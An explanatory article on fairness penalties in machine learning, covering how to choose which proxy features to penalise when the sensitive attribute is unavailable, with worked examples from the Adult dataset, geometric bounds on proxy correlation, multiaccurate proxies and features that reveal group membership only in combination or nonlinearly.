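# Which features to penalise for unfairness: correlation with the sensitive attribute and correlation with the label

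## What it means to penalise a feature for unfairness

A fairness penalty is a term that developers add to a machine-learning model's training objective so that its predictions depend less on a chosen variable, such as sex or race. The penalty grows as the predictions correlate more strongly with that variable, so training weakens the correlation but loses some predictive performance. Developers need the penalty because a model can discriminate by sex even when sex is not an input, by using other features that correlate with it. If developers have no data on people's sex, they can penalise those other features instead, but they have to decide which ones.

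The Adult dataset, a common test case in fairness research, shows why the decision is hard. Each of its 48,842 records describes a person who answered the US Current Population Survey in March 1994, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The task is to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year from age, education, occupation, marital status and other similar features. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) puts that threshold at the 76th percentile of all incomes at the time and the 89th percentile of women's. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31.25% of men and 11.36% of women in the dataset earned more than the threshold.

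Suppose the developers now delete the sex column. The "relationship" column still contains "Husband" for 19,716 people, practically all of them men, and "Wife" for 2,331 people, 99.9% of them women (Sharma, 2026, *Now You See Me Now You Don't*). This column alone therefore reveals the person's sex in about 45% of the records. Ceccon and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sex from all the columns except sex. It reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning that, given a randomly drawn man and woman, it ranks the man as more likely to be male 93% of the time.

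Lenders face the same problem in practice. US consumer lenders leave race and sex out of their models to comply with the law. But Goel (2025) and co-authors audited about 80,000 personal loans from one online platform and found that its model overestimated the risk of lending to women.

### The terms

The *sensitive attribute*, S, is the group membership that predictions should not depend on, which in this example is sex. Lawyers call it a protected attribute. The *label*, Y, is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here an income above $50,000. This record can contain systematic error against one group, which researchers call *label bias*. The *prediction*, Ŷ, is the model's output for a person, either a score between 0 and 1 or a yes/no decision.

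A *proxy feature* carries information about the sensitive attribute, though some regulators reserve the term for features that predict the outcome only through that information. An *informative feature* helps predict the label for reasons other than group membership.

A feature can correlate with both the sensitive attribute and the label, as marital status does in Adult. It is a proxy for sex, since men make up 88.9% of people listed as married with a civilian spouse but only 66.8% of the whole dataset. It also predicts income. Ceccon and colleagues report that 44.5% of married people are high earners, compared with 6.7% of the rest. If marital status predicted income only because married people in this dataset are mostly men, the rates for men and women given above would imply high-earner shares of roughly 29% among the married and 21% among the unmarried. The actual gap is several times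 wider, so marital status must carry information about income beyond what sex provides.

### Covariance and correlation

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For each person, take how far each quantity lies from its average, multiply the two distances, and average the products over all n people:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)$$

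Its size depends on the units. The Pearson correlation removes the units by dividing by the two standard deviations (the typical distances from the average), which confines the result to the range from −1 to 1:

$$\rho_{A,B} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{\sigma_A\,\sigma_B}$$

Sharma reports a correlation of 0.43 between marital status and sex in Adult, with "married" and "male" each coded as 1. Married people make up 45.8% of the records, and 88.9% of them are male, compared with 66.8% of all records. The covariance is the share of records with both values at 1, minus the share expected if the two variables were unrelated: 0.458 × 0.889 − 0.458 × 0.668 = 0.101. Dividing this by the product of the standard deviations, 0.498 and 0.471, gives the correlation: 0.101 / (0.498 × 0.471) = 0.43.

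The same arithmetic on the income rates above gives a correlation of about 0.44 between marital status and the label, and about 0.21 between sex and the label. So marital status correlates with sex almost exactly as strongly as with the label.

### Two ways to measure the unfairness of predictions

Researchers judge the outcome of a penalty mostly by two gaps. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between groups in average prediction, or in the rate of positive decisions. The *equal opportunity gap* is the same difference among only those people whose label is positive. Both can be read off a small table of invented counts for 200 people:

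| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Label positive (earns over $50,000) | 40 | 20 |
| Positive decisions by the model | 40 | 16 |
| Positive decisions among people with a positive label | 30 | 12 |

The model classifies 40% of the men and 16% of the women as high earners, a demographic parity gap of 0.24. Among actual high earners, it correctly classifies 30 of 40 men (75%) and 12 of 20 women (60%), an equal opportunity gap of 0.15.

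A model can satisfy equal opportunity without satisfying demographic parity. One that reproduced every label in the table would have an equal opportunity gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 0.20, because the rate of positive labels differs by that much between the groups. The difference in Adult is also 0.20, so closing the demographic parity gap there requires some predictions to differ from the recorded labels. Whether that is a loss or a correction depends on how far one trusts the labels.

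Both gaps tie directly to covariance. When S has two values and a share p of people belong to one group,

$$\mathrm{cov}(\hat Y,S) = p(1-p)\times\text{(demographic parity gap)}$$

In the table this is 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06. Reducing the covariance between predictions and sex to zero therefore closes the demographic parity gap in average prediction, and doing so among label-positive people alone closes the equal opportunity gap. This identity is the whole justification for penalising covariance with S, but it does not automatically apply when a feature replaces S.

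(Published figures need some care. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, compute both gaps from average scores, while Ceccon and colleagues compute them from yes/no decisions, and the same model can have quite different gaps under the two conventions.)

### The penalised objective

Most methods of this type share one template, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, write as a loss for usefulness plus a constant times a loss for unfairness. With K chosen features in the unfairness part, training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

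$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i,\hat y_i)\;+\;\eta\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lambda_j\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})\right|$$

The first sum is the ordinary prediction loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. In the second part, x<sub>ij</sub> is the value of feature j for person i, and the expression between the bars is n times the covariance between that feature and the predictions. The bars make positive and negative covariance count alike. The number λ<sub>j</sub> is the *penalty weight* of feature j, and η sets the strength of the whole penalty. When η is zero, training minimises only the prediction loss. As η rises, predictive performance usually falls, and this loss of performance is the *accuracy cost*.

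Penalising covariance instead of correlation keeps the formula simple but causes two problems. First, covariance depends on the feature's units. Recording age in months instead of years would multiply its covariance with the predictions by twelve, so penalty weights are comparable only when the features share a scale. Second, a model can reduce the covariance by moving its scores closer together, say from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.45 and 0.55, without changing their ranking or their correlation with the feature. Zhao and colleagues, who use this objective, treat the two measures as differing by a constant factor. The spread of the feature is constant, but the spread of the predictions changes as the model trains.

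### Three acts that are easy to confuse

*Dropping* a feature removes it from the inputs. *Penalising a feature* keeps it as an input but discourages predictions that correlate with it. *Penalising the sensitive attribute* discourages predictions that correlate with S, regardless of how they correlate with individual features.

A toy model shows how far dropping and penalising differ. Let a score add up weekly working hours h and marital status m, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.3 between them:

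$$\text{score} = h + a\,m, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(\text{score},m) = 0.3 + a$$

Dropping marital status sets a to 0, but the score still has a covariance of 0.3 with marital status because married people in this example work longer hours. A strong penalty on marital status instead drives a to −0.3, which removes the covariance. The model now uses marital status to subtract from married people's scores what their longer hours add on average. Without the feature, it could satisfy the penalty only by relying less on hours.

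A penalty on sex is looser because it still lets predictions correlate with marital status, as long as other features offset the resulting difference between men and women.

Zhao and colleagues tested all three methods on the Adult dataset, with age, relationship and marital status as the features to drop or penalise. An ordinary neural network was 85.6% accurate. Accuracy was 80.1% after dropping the three features, 84.5% when penalising sex itself, and 83.2% when penalising the three features with weights that the FairRF method learns from the data. Dropping the features improved one measure of fairness but worsened another by more: the demographic parity gap fell from 0.089 to 0.071, while the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.046 to 0.124. The accuracies were in the same order on two other datasets. Each figure is an average over five runs. Because the strength of a penalty is adjustable,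 the order of the methods is more informative than the exact differences between them.

Penalising a feature requires data only on that feature, whereas penalising the sensitive attribute S requires knowing S for at least some of the training records. S is not needed for the people the finished model is used to assess.

### An early use in a working product

Researchers added unfairness terms to training objectives before companies reported doing so. In *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, Bechavod and Ligett (2017) reduced their measure of unfairness to nearly zero on several datasets while accuracy stayed high. Accuracy fell most on the Adult dataset, where unfairness was initially highest.

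Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, then described a correlation penalty in a production system at Google. Their model predicts whether an item breaks a product policy, and the service acts against the items the model flags. A false alarm harms the user behind the item, so the team compared groups by false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items the model flags. This is equal opportunity with the labels reversed, since the good outcome here is a negative one. Their penalty, added to the loss, is the absolute correlation between the model's score and group membership, computed only over items that human raters had judged to be within the policy.

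Before the penalty, the false-positive rate for one group, which the paper does not name, was 1.44 times the rate for everyone else. With the penalty, it was 1.05 times. The team also tried adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the group from the model's internal state while the model learns to prevent it. This did equally well, at 1.04 times, but training was unstable, so the team preferred the penalty.

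Replacing the original linear model with a small neural network had already reduced the ratio from 2.62 to 1.44, a larger reduction than the penalty achieved. The penalty for the first group barely changed the ratio for a second group (1.37 to 1.31). A further penalty reduced the second group's ratio to 1.11, but its false-positive rate did not fall, so the gap narrowed without making that group's members better off.

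### Why the sensitive attribute is often missing

Beutel and colleagues could penalise group membership because a small number of users had volunteered that information. Many developers lack such data for legal, commercial and personal reasons.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, point to European data protection law, which restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religion, and to US credit rules, under which lenders are expected to be fair without collecting an applicant's race or sex. People also decline to disclose such information, for instance when they apply for jobs in a field dominated by the other sex and fear discrimination. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, add that companies avoid collecting sensitive data because they habitually collect as little personal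 data as possible and fear bad press.

The legal obstacle in Europe recently shrank. Amendments to the EU's AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, and they widen the legal basis for using sensitive data to counter bias. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the conditions: the use must be strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data must not suffice, and the developer must delete the data once the bias is corrected. Even with this exception, many developers will still train without S.

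A developer who has no data on the sensitive attribute S cannot compute any feature's correlation with it. Zhao and colleagues instead use domain knowledge and earlier studies to identify the related features. US lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses, as Sharma describes, and test features against the estimate.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work in or around US lending about how lenders review features for fairness. Reviewers typically ask first whether a feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then check whether it is "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". Many institutions sort features into green, yellow and red lists and bar models from using those on the red list.

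### By which correlation should one choose?

The lenders' two checks correspond roughly to the two correlations a developer might rank features by. Ranking by correlation with the sensitive attribute identifies the strongest proxies, on the reasoning that predictions that don't depend on a close proxy for sex will mostly not depend on sex. Ranking by correlation with the label indicates how much accuracy a penalty would sacrifice, which should be little for a feature that barely predicts the outcome and a lot for a strong predictor.

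But a strong correlation with the label can also be a reason to penalise a feature. A model is likely to make little use of a feature that doesn't help predict the label, so that feature may pass little information about sex into the predictions, even if it is strongly correlated with sex. Differences between groups are most likely to reach the predictions through features that predict the label well.

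One sensible compromise seems to be to score a feature by its correlation with the sensitive attribute S minus its correlation with the label Y. For marital status in the Adult dataset, this score is 0.43 − 0.44, or about zero.

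## Does removing a proxy's influence remove the sensitive attribute's influence?

Ranking features by their correlation with S makes sense only if removing a proxy's influence on the predictions also removes most of the influence of sex or race. Regulators may reason in the same way: Ceccon and colleagues note that policymakers may expect developers to find strong proxies and eliminate them from models that make automated decisions. Zhao and colleagues give the argument its most explicit form, for developers who have no data on S:

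1. A model trained without S can still be unfair, because some of its inputs correlate strongly with S.
2. Domain knowledge can identify those inputs.
3. A penalty can bring their correlation with the predictions close to zero.
4. Predictions that are uncorrelated with a feature close to S are nearly uncorrelated with S.
5. Predictions that are uncorrelated with S are fair.

A strong enough penalty will usually bring the predictions' correlation with the penalised features close to zero, but this does not guarantee that their correlation with S is also close to zero. Zero correlation with S would close the demographic parity gap in average prediction, by the covariance identity given earlier, though a gap can remain once a cut-off turns scores into yes/no decisions.

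### Correlations as angles

Two variables that are each positively correlated with a third need not be positively correlated with each other. In the data of *Paradoxes in Film Ratings*, newer films tend to be longer (a correlation of 0.509) and longer films tend to have higher ratings (0.318), yet newer films have slightly lower ratings, if anything (−0.148). The first two correlations guarantee a positive third only when they are strong enough, and geometry shows how strong they must be.

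A variable measured on n people can be represented as an arrow in n-dimensional space. Each coordinate is one person's value minus the variable's average, divided by its standard deviation. The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the arrow for a feature f makes an angle α with the arrow for the sensitive attribute S and an angle β with the arrow for the predictions Ŷ. The angle between S and Ŷ is then at least the difference between α and β, and at most their sum (or 360° minus the sum, if the sum exceeds 180°). The correlation between S and Ŷ therefore lies between cos(α + β) and cos(α − β).

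A fully effective penalty makes β a right angle. The angle between S and Ŷ then lies within α of 90°, and since the feature's correlation with S is r = cos α,

$$|\rho_{\hat Y,S}|\;\le\;\sin\alpha\;=\;\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Theorem 2 of Zhao and colleagues extends this statement to penalties that leave Ŷ within a small angle δ of perpendicular to the feature, in which case the ceiling becomes sin(α + δ). They conclude that the predictions are insensitive to S when r is close to 1 and δ is close to 0. That is correct, but r has to be very close to 1.

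### How strong the proxy has to be

| Correlation of the feature with S | Angle α | Highest possible correlation between predictions and S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 72.5° | 0.95 |
| 0.43 (marital status in Adult) | 64.5° | 0.90 |
| 0.58 ("Husband" in Adult) | 54.5° | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.44 |
| 0.995 | 5.7° | 0.10 |

The figure for "Husband" follows from the counts given earlier.

Even if a feature's correlation with the sensitive attribute is 0.90, which most people would call an extremely good proxy, the theorem's ceiling on the correlation between the predictions and the sensitive attribute is 0.44. That is about twice the correlation between sex and recorded income in Adult, which is 0.21, so the theorem does not rule out predictions that depend on sex more than the recorded incomes do. If the penalty is imperfect and leaves a correlation of 0.1 between the feature and the predictions,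 the ceiling rises to 0.52.

Could a cleverer proof lower these ceilings? Not without further assumptions. A proof in *when is correlation transitive* shows that for any pair of correlations, some set of three variables reaches the limit exactly. An invented case with 100 men and 100 women shows what this looks like. Suppose 65 of the men and 35 of the women are married, which gives marital status a correlation of 0.30 with sex. The model also has a column of titles, coded 1 for "Mr" and −1 for "Ms", and marital status is coded 1 for married and −1 for unmarried. Let the score be the title minus 0.3 times marital status:

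| | Married | Unmarried | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.7 (65 people) | 1.3 (35 people) | 0.91 |
| Women | −1.3 (35 people) | −0.7 (65 people) | −0.91 |
| Average score | 0 | 0 | |

Married and unmarried people have the same average score, so a penalty on marital status is zero. But the score's correlation with sex is 0.95, the maximum possible under the theorem.

### Penalising several features

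Developers rarely penalise only one feature. For a set of features, Zhao and colleagues intersect the ranges that the individual features permit, which amounts to using only the feature closest to the sensitive attribute S. They acknowledge that the resulting range is usually not tight. Ordinary regression gives a tighter range.

Regress S on the K penalised features, so that

$$S=b_0+\sum_{j=1}^{K}b_jf_j+e$$

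where e is the part of S that no weighted sum of the features can reproduce. If the predictions are uncorrelated with every feature, they are also uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the features. All their covariance with S must then come from e, and a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

$$|\mathrm{cov}(\hat Y,S)|=|\mathrm{cov}(\hat Y,e)|\le\sigma_{\hat Y}\,\sigma_e=\sigma_{\hat Y}\,\sigma_S\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

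Here R² is the share of S's variance that the features jointly explain. Dividing by the standard deviations of Ŷ and S gives an upper bound of √(1−R²) on the correlation.

How much a second feature helps depends on its overlap with the first. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.58 with S. If they are uncorrelated with each other, R² is 0.67 and adding the second feature lowers the ceiling from 0.81 to 0.57. If their correlation with each other is 0.9, R² is only 0.35 and the ceiling only falls to 0.80. A list of the features with the highest individual correlations can easily consist of near-duplicates, so it may protect less than a more varied list of more weakly correlated features.

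In the Adult dataset, "Husband" and "Wife" together explain about 38% of the variance in sex (R² ≈ 0.38), because more than half of the records contain neither entry. Penalising both therefore gives a ceiling of 0.79. A ceiling of 0.10 would require the penalised features to explain 99% of the variance.

### A weak guarantee is not a failed method

The ceiling describes the worst case. For a single feature, the correlation between predictions and S is exactly

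$$\rho_{\hat Y,S}=r\,\rho_{f,\hat Y}+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho_{f,\hat Y}^2}\;\kappa$$

where κ is the partial correlation: the correlation that remains between Ŷ and S after subtracting from each the part that f predicts linearly. The penalty removes the first term. Suppose r is 0.58, the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the feature, and κ is 0.1. The predictions then have a correlation of 0.36 with S before the penalty. If κ stays the same, the penalty reduces this to 0.08, far below the ceiling of 0.81.

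There is some reason to expect κ to be small. *When is correlation transitive* proves that, for three arrows in random directions, the expected value of the unknown correlation is the product of the two known ones. The penalty makes one of the known correlations zero, so the expected value is also zero.

But training fits the predictions to the label, so their direction isn't random. If the label differs between men and women, the model can fit that difference through unpenalised features, and κ may rise during training. How far it can rise depends on the other inputs. In the invented example above, the model needed a column identical to sex to reach the ceiling. In general, let Q be the share of S's variance explained by the best possible prediction of S from all the model's inputs. Predictions computed from those inputs can't explain more of S's variance than this, so the ceiling for one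 penalised feature falls to √(Q − r²). With r = 0.58 and Q = 0.40, the ceiling is 0.25 instead of 0.81.

So the same proxy can be nearly sufficient in one dataset and nearly useless in another. A developer without data on S cannot compute r or Q.

The results on Adult are better than the theorem suggests. The theorem guarantees almost nothing at a correlation of 0.43, which is the correlation between marital status and sex, but Zhao and colleagues still reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.089 to 0.066 by penalising three features. Penalising sex itself reduced the gap to 0.058.

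### Predictions that are fair only towards a guess

Making predictions independent of a best guess of each person's group does not guarantee that they are independent of the actual group, S, even if the guess combines all the inputs to avoid relying on weak individual proxies. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two counterexamples. The guarantee fails even though independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation, since the whole distribution of predictions must be the same for both guessed groups.

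Their first example has two equally large groups, called A and B here, and a single input X between 0 and 1, which is also the outcome to predict:

| Range of X | Share of group A | Share of group B | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% | A |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% | B |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | B |

People are spread evenly within each range. The guess is right for 80% of group A and all of group B, or 90% overall. The most accurate predictor that is independent of the guess adds 0.3 to X for people guessed to be in A and subtracts 0.2 for those guessed to be in B. Predictions for both guessed groups are then spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. But predictions still depend on the real group, since 40% of group A and 60% of group B get predictions between 0.3 and 0.55.

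The misclassified members of A all have X above 0.75, so they end up in the upper half of the predictions, and no member of B balances them. This imbalance would not have arisen if the guess had been wrong for a random 20% of group A.

Before the correction, the average prediction was 0.375 for A and 0.725 for B, a gap of 0.35. Afterwards, the averages were 0.575 and 0.525, a gap of 0.05 with A now higher. The example shows that removing the influence of the guess does not necessarily remove the influence of S, although the correction did remove most of the gap.

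In the other counterexample, the developer takes a related shortcut, designing a correction with the real S but applying it with the guess when the model is in use. One group's values of X are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0.5 to 1. The correction would give both groups the same distribution of predictions if it used the real S, but with the guess, 25% of the first group and 50% of the second receive predictions above 0.625.

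Generali Lince and colleagues also tested this shortcut on real data, including data on 1,994 US communities, where the model had to predict rates of violent crime. There the shortcut gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than FairReg, an existing method. Their own method, which uses each person's estimated probability of belonging to a group instead of a yes/no guess, generally matched or beat the competing methods.

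Wrong guesses also distort the measurement of unfairness. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can make a model's bias look smaller or larger than it is. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that when regressions use estimated race, the estimated disparities become weighted mixtures of several groups' effects, with weights that depend on who is misclassified as what. It recommends treating such tests as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. A lender who penalises a proxy and then checks the result against estimated race could therefore be misled by both the penalty and the check.

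### Gains from loosely related groups

Earlier experiments at Google had more encouraging results. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) added a constant for each proxy group to the scores of trained classifiers. They chose the constants to make the classifiers fairer towards those groups, then measured fairness towards the groups they actually wanted to protect.

Their main measure was coverage error: the difference between the share of a group that the model classifies as positive and the share whose label is positive, averaged over the groups. These are the errors on test data, in percentage points:

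| Groups to protect | Proxy groups | No correction | Corrected for proxy groups | Corrected for the groups themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium and large businesses | Number of user photos | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| Sex (Adult) | Race | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| Race (Adult) | Sex | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 16 world regions | Chain business or not | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |
| 35 countries | 24 languages | 21.85 | 23.86 | 24.14 |

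The two Adult rows surprised the researchers, because race and sex are only weakly related. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points in both cases. In the last row, many of the languages and countries had too few examples, so the constants fitted noise in the training data and increased the test error. Restricting the correction to the ten largest languages reduced the error slightly, to 20.81.

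The extra constants alone do not explain the gains on Adult. When the team chose constants for the race groups to maximise accuracy instead of fairness, the coverage error for sex rose to 3.62. The gains more likely come from the measure, because if a model classifies too few people as positive in every group, correcting this for one way of dividing the population will partly correct it for any other.

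These results are also limited as evidence about demographic parity, because a model with no coverage error would reproduce the 0.20 difference between men's and women's rates of high income in Adult, whereas Zhao and colleagues want to reduce such differences. The same proxies barely helped with equal opportunity. Correcting for race reduced the error for sex from 6.04 to 5.58, while correcting for sex itself reduced it to 0.43.

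Gupta and colleagues explain the mixed results in terms of the model's parameters. A proxy group is useful if making the model fair to it moves the parameters in the same direction as making the model fair to the real group. If no parameters make the model fair to both groups, enforcing fairness for the proxy group can reduce accuracy and make the model less fair to the real group.

### When fairness does transfer

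*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) turns this intuition into an exact condition. In the paper's setting, someone who has data on S trains a proxy z(x), a number calculated from a person's other features. Developers without access to S then use the proxy instead.

Suppose S is 1 for women and 0 for men. For demographic parity, the proxy must have the same average as S over the whole population and among the people each model under consideration accepts. This property is called *multiaccuracy*. If a model accepts 1,000 people of whom 300 are women, the proxy values of all 1,000 must add up to 300. The share of women accepted is then the same whether calculated from the proxy or from S, so a model that is fair by one calculation is also fair by the other.

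The proxy does not have to identify individuals correctly. For demographic parity, the true probability of belonging to the group, given all the other features, always qualifies. Its correlation with S may be only 0.6, in which case the simple theorem would allow a remaining correlation of up to 0.8. But this probability contains all the information about S in the inputs, so r² equals Q and the sharper ceiling, √(Q − r²), is zero.

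In the first counterexample above, the probability works and the best guess fails because people with X above 0.75 have a one-in-three chance of belonging to group A, which the best guess rounds down to zero. Counting each of them as one third of a member of A correctly shows that the band from 0.3 to 0.55 contains 40% of A and 60% of B. Counting by the best guess gives 50% for both.

For fairness in error rates, the proxy's averages must also be right among the people each model misclassifies. The true probability is certain to meet this stricter condition only if S and the label are independent given the other features.

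Diana and colleagues tested proxies of this kind on census survey data from New York State, aiming for equal error rates. When the task was predicting income and the sensitive attribute was age (under or over 40), models trained with the multiaccurate proxy had nearly the same accuracy and fairness as models trained with real ages, and brought the difference in error rates close to zero. Models trained with a yes/no guess of age could not get the difference below about 0.01. When the sensitive attribute was sex, the smallest difference achieved with the multiaccurate proxy was about 0.007 larger than with the real data. Models trained with the yes/no guess achieved a smaller difference than those trained with the multiaccurate proxy, but lost considerable accuracy.

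On some other tasks the multiaccurate proxy failed, and the resulting models violated the fairness limits. Each failure was detectable during the proxy's training, when the true values of S were available for comparison. A developer who picks features from domain knowledge alone cannot check for failure this way.

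## What a correlation with the sensitive attribute misses

A developer who knows S for a sample of people, collected for an audit for instance, can rank features by their correlation with S. The ranking is easy to compute, but each correlation measures only the linear relationship between one feature and S, averaged over the whole population. The ranking also doesn't account for how the model will combine the features. A low-ranked feature can therefore help to reveal exactly who belongs to the group, and penalising the top-ranked feature can make the predictions less fair.

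### Features that reveal the group only in combination

Suppose S has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the dataset contains two features, A and B. Feature B is random noise N, unrelated to S, with a standard deviation of 3. Feature A is S plus the same noise:

$$A=S+N,\qquad B=N,\qquad A-B=S$$

The variance of A is 1 + 9 = 10, so its correlation with S is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. The correlation of B with S is zero. The ranking puts B last, but a model that subtracts B from A recovers S exactly. Company records could easily contain such a pair. If one column holds all days of leave and another holds all leave except maternity leave, each may be only weakly related to sex, but the difference between them identifies women who took maternity leave.

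Penalising A but not B achieves almost nothing. As with the column of titles in the earlier example, the model can satisfy the penalty with a score that is still strongly correlated with S. In this case the score is A − (10/9)B, and its correlation with S is 0.95. Penalising B as well would prevent this.

In real data, a combination of inputs can correlate more strongly with S than any single input does. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, searched trained models for combinations of inputs that correlate strongly with S and also account for much of the variation in the predictions. One of their models predicted violent crime from 90 inputs in the US communities data, and S was the difference between the black and white shares of the population. The best single input had a correlation of 0.85 with S, and a combination of 58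 inputs reached at least 0.92, which reduces the unexplained share of S's variance from 27% to 15%.

Their other model imitated a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. It had only eight inputs, and no combination of them that accounted for more than 5% of the variance in predictions had a correlation with race above about 0.2. So checking combinations of inputs matters more when a dataset has many of them.

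A linear regression of S on all the features would expose the pair A and B, but not every combination that reveals S. Suppose S is 0 or 1 with equal probability, C is a coin flip unrelated to S, and D is 1 when exactly one of S and C is 1. C and D are each 1 for half the people in both groups, so neither feature alone reveals anything about S. A linear regression on both explains none of the variance in S, even though S is 1 exactly when C and D differ. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) uses a similar example to explain *synergistic* information, which two features contain together but neither contains alone.

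*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives a less artificial case. A school admitted only boys until a certain year and both sexes afterwards. Many of its graduates are women, and so are many people old enough to have graduated before the change, but every graduate of the school who is that old is a man. To find such combinations, the paper suggests training a model to predict S from a set of features, using the same type of model that the developer will deploy. The AUC of 0.93 for predicting sex in Adult is a result of this kind of test.

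After a joint check, the developer still has to decide which features to penalise. One way to divide the responsibility is the *Shapley value* from game theory, which is a feature's average contribution over every order in which the features can be added. In the first example, A explains 10% of the variance in S if it is added first and 100% if it is added after B, an average of 55%. B explains nothing if it is added first and the remaining 90% if it is added after A, so it gets 45% of the responsibility despite having zero correlation with S. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) derives a fast way to make the same division for HSIC, a measure of dependence explained below.

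Computer scientists call this general problem *redundant encoding*. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) use the term for replacing an explicit test of group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. One example is redlining, in which a business avoids certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there. Dwork and colleagues warn that months or years of online activity may encode group membership without anyone noticing.

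When the other features encode S completely, excluding S from the inputs doesn't limit the decisions a model can make. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) note in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that if some function g recovers S from the other features x, any decision rule f(x, S) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without S as an input.

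### Features that reveal the group for only a few people

Take 10,000 people, half of whom belong to the group, and a yes/no feature that is true for 1% of members and nobody else. There are 50 people with a "yes", all of them members. The covariance with S is 0.005 − 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and the standard deviations are 0.0705 and 0.5, so the correlation is

$$\frac{0.0025}{0.0705\times0.5}=0.07$$

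A developer would normally ignore a correlation of 0.07. That is reasonable for the demographic parity gap, because a model that rejected everyone with a "yes" and accepted everyone else would have a gap of only one percentage point. But the model would reject 50 people for something that only members have.

Courts can treat a rule that disadvantages only members of one group as direct discrimination, even if it leaves most of that group unharmed. Weerts and colleagues cite the British case *James v Eastleigh*, about a swimming pool that was free for people over the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, a small share of all men, but everyone it disadvantaged was a man. UK judges look at whether everyone disadvantaged belongs to the group, whereas a correlation also depends on how many of the group's members the rule affects.

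The Adult dataset contains a milder example. The counts that Weerts and colleagues report give the entry "Wife" a correlation of only 0.32 with being female, because only 14% of the women have it. Ranking features by correlation therefore puts marital status (0.43) above "Wife", although "Wife" identifies a person's sex far more reliably than being married does.

Sharma, who proposes a test based on the highest concentration of group members anywhere in a feature's range, compared it with the usual measures on 10,000 artificial records. A fifth of the people belonged to the group. At the strongest setting, three features with similar peak concentrations had very different correlations:

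| Type of feature | Highest share of group members | Correlation with S |
|---|---|---|
| Membership rises smoothly with the feature | 95% | 0.65 |
| Membership is high in one pocket | 91% | 0.02 |
| Yes/no feature, "yes" for 1% of people | 92% | 0.19 |

A cut-off of 0.2 would catch only the smooth feature. Lowering it enough to catch the pocket would also flag nearly every other feature.

### Relationships that are not straight lines

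A feature can have zero correlation with the sensitive attribute even when it reveals everyone's group. Suppose 100 people outside a group all work 40 hours a week, while 50 members work 20 hours and 50 work 60. Members and non-members both average 40 hours, so hours have no correlation with membership. But two cut-offs, at 30 and 50 hours, separate members from non-members perfectly, and a decision tree could easily learn them.

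The fairness penalty also uses covariance, so it misses the same relationship. A model that accepts exactly the people who work 40 hours accepts every non-member and no member. Its decisions have zero covariance with hours, so a penalty on hours would not discourage this model, however heavily the penalty is weighted. The developer would have to penalise a transformed feature, such as the distance from 40 hours.

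*Mutual information* detects relationships of any shape. It measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about S, by comparing how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

$$I(f;S)=\sum_{f,s}p(f,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(f,s)}{p(f)\,p(s)}$$

In the example, a quarter of people are members who work 20 hours. If hours and membership were unrelated, the share would be 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so this pair contributes 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.125) = 0.25 bits to the mutual information. Members who work 60 hours contribute another 0.25 and non-members 0.5. The total is 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty about membership in a group containing half the population.

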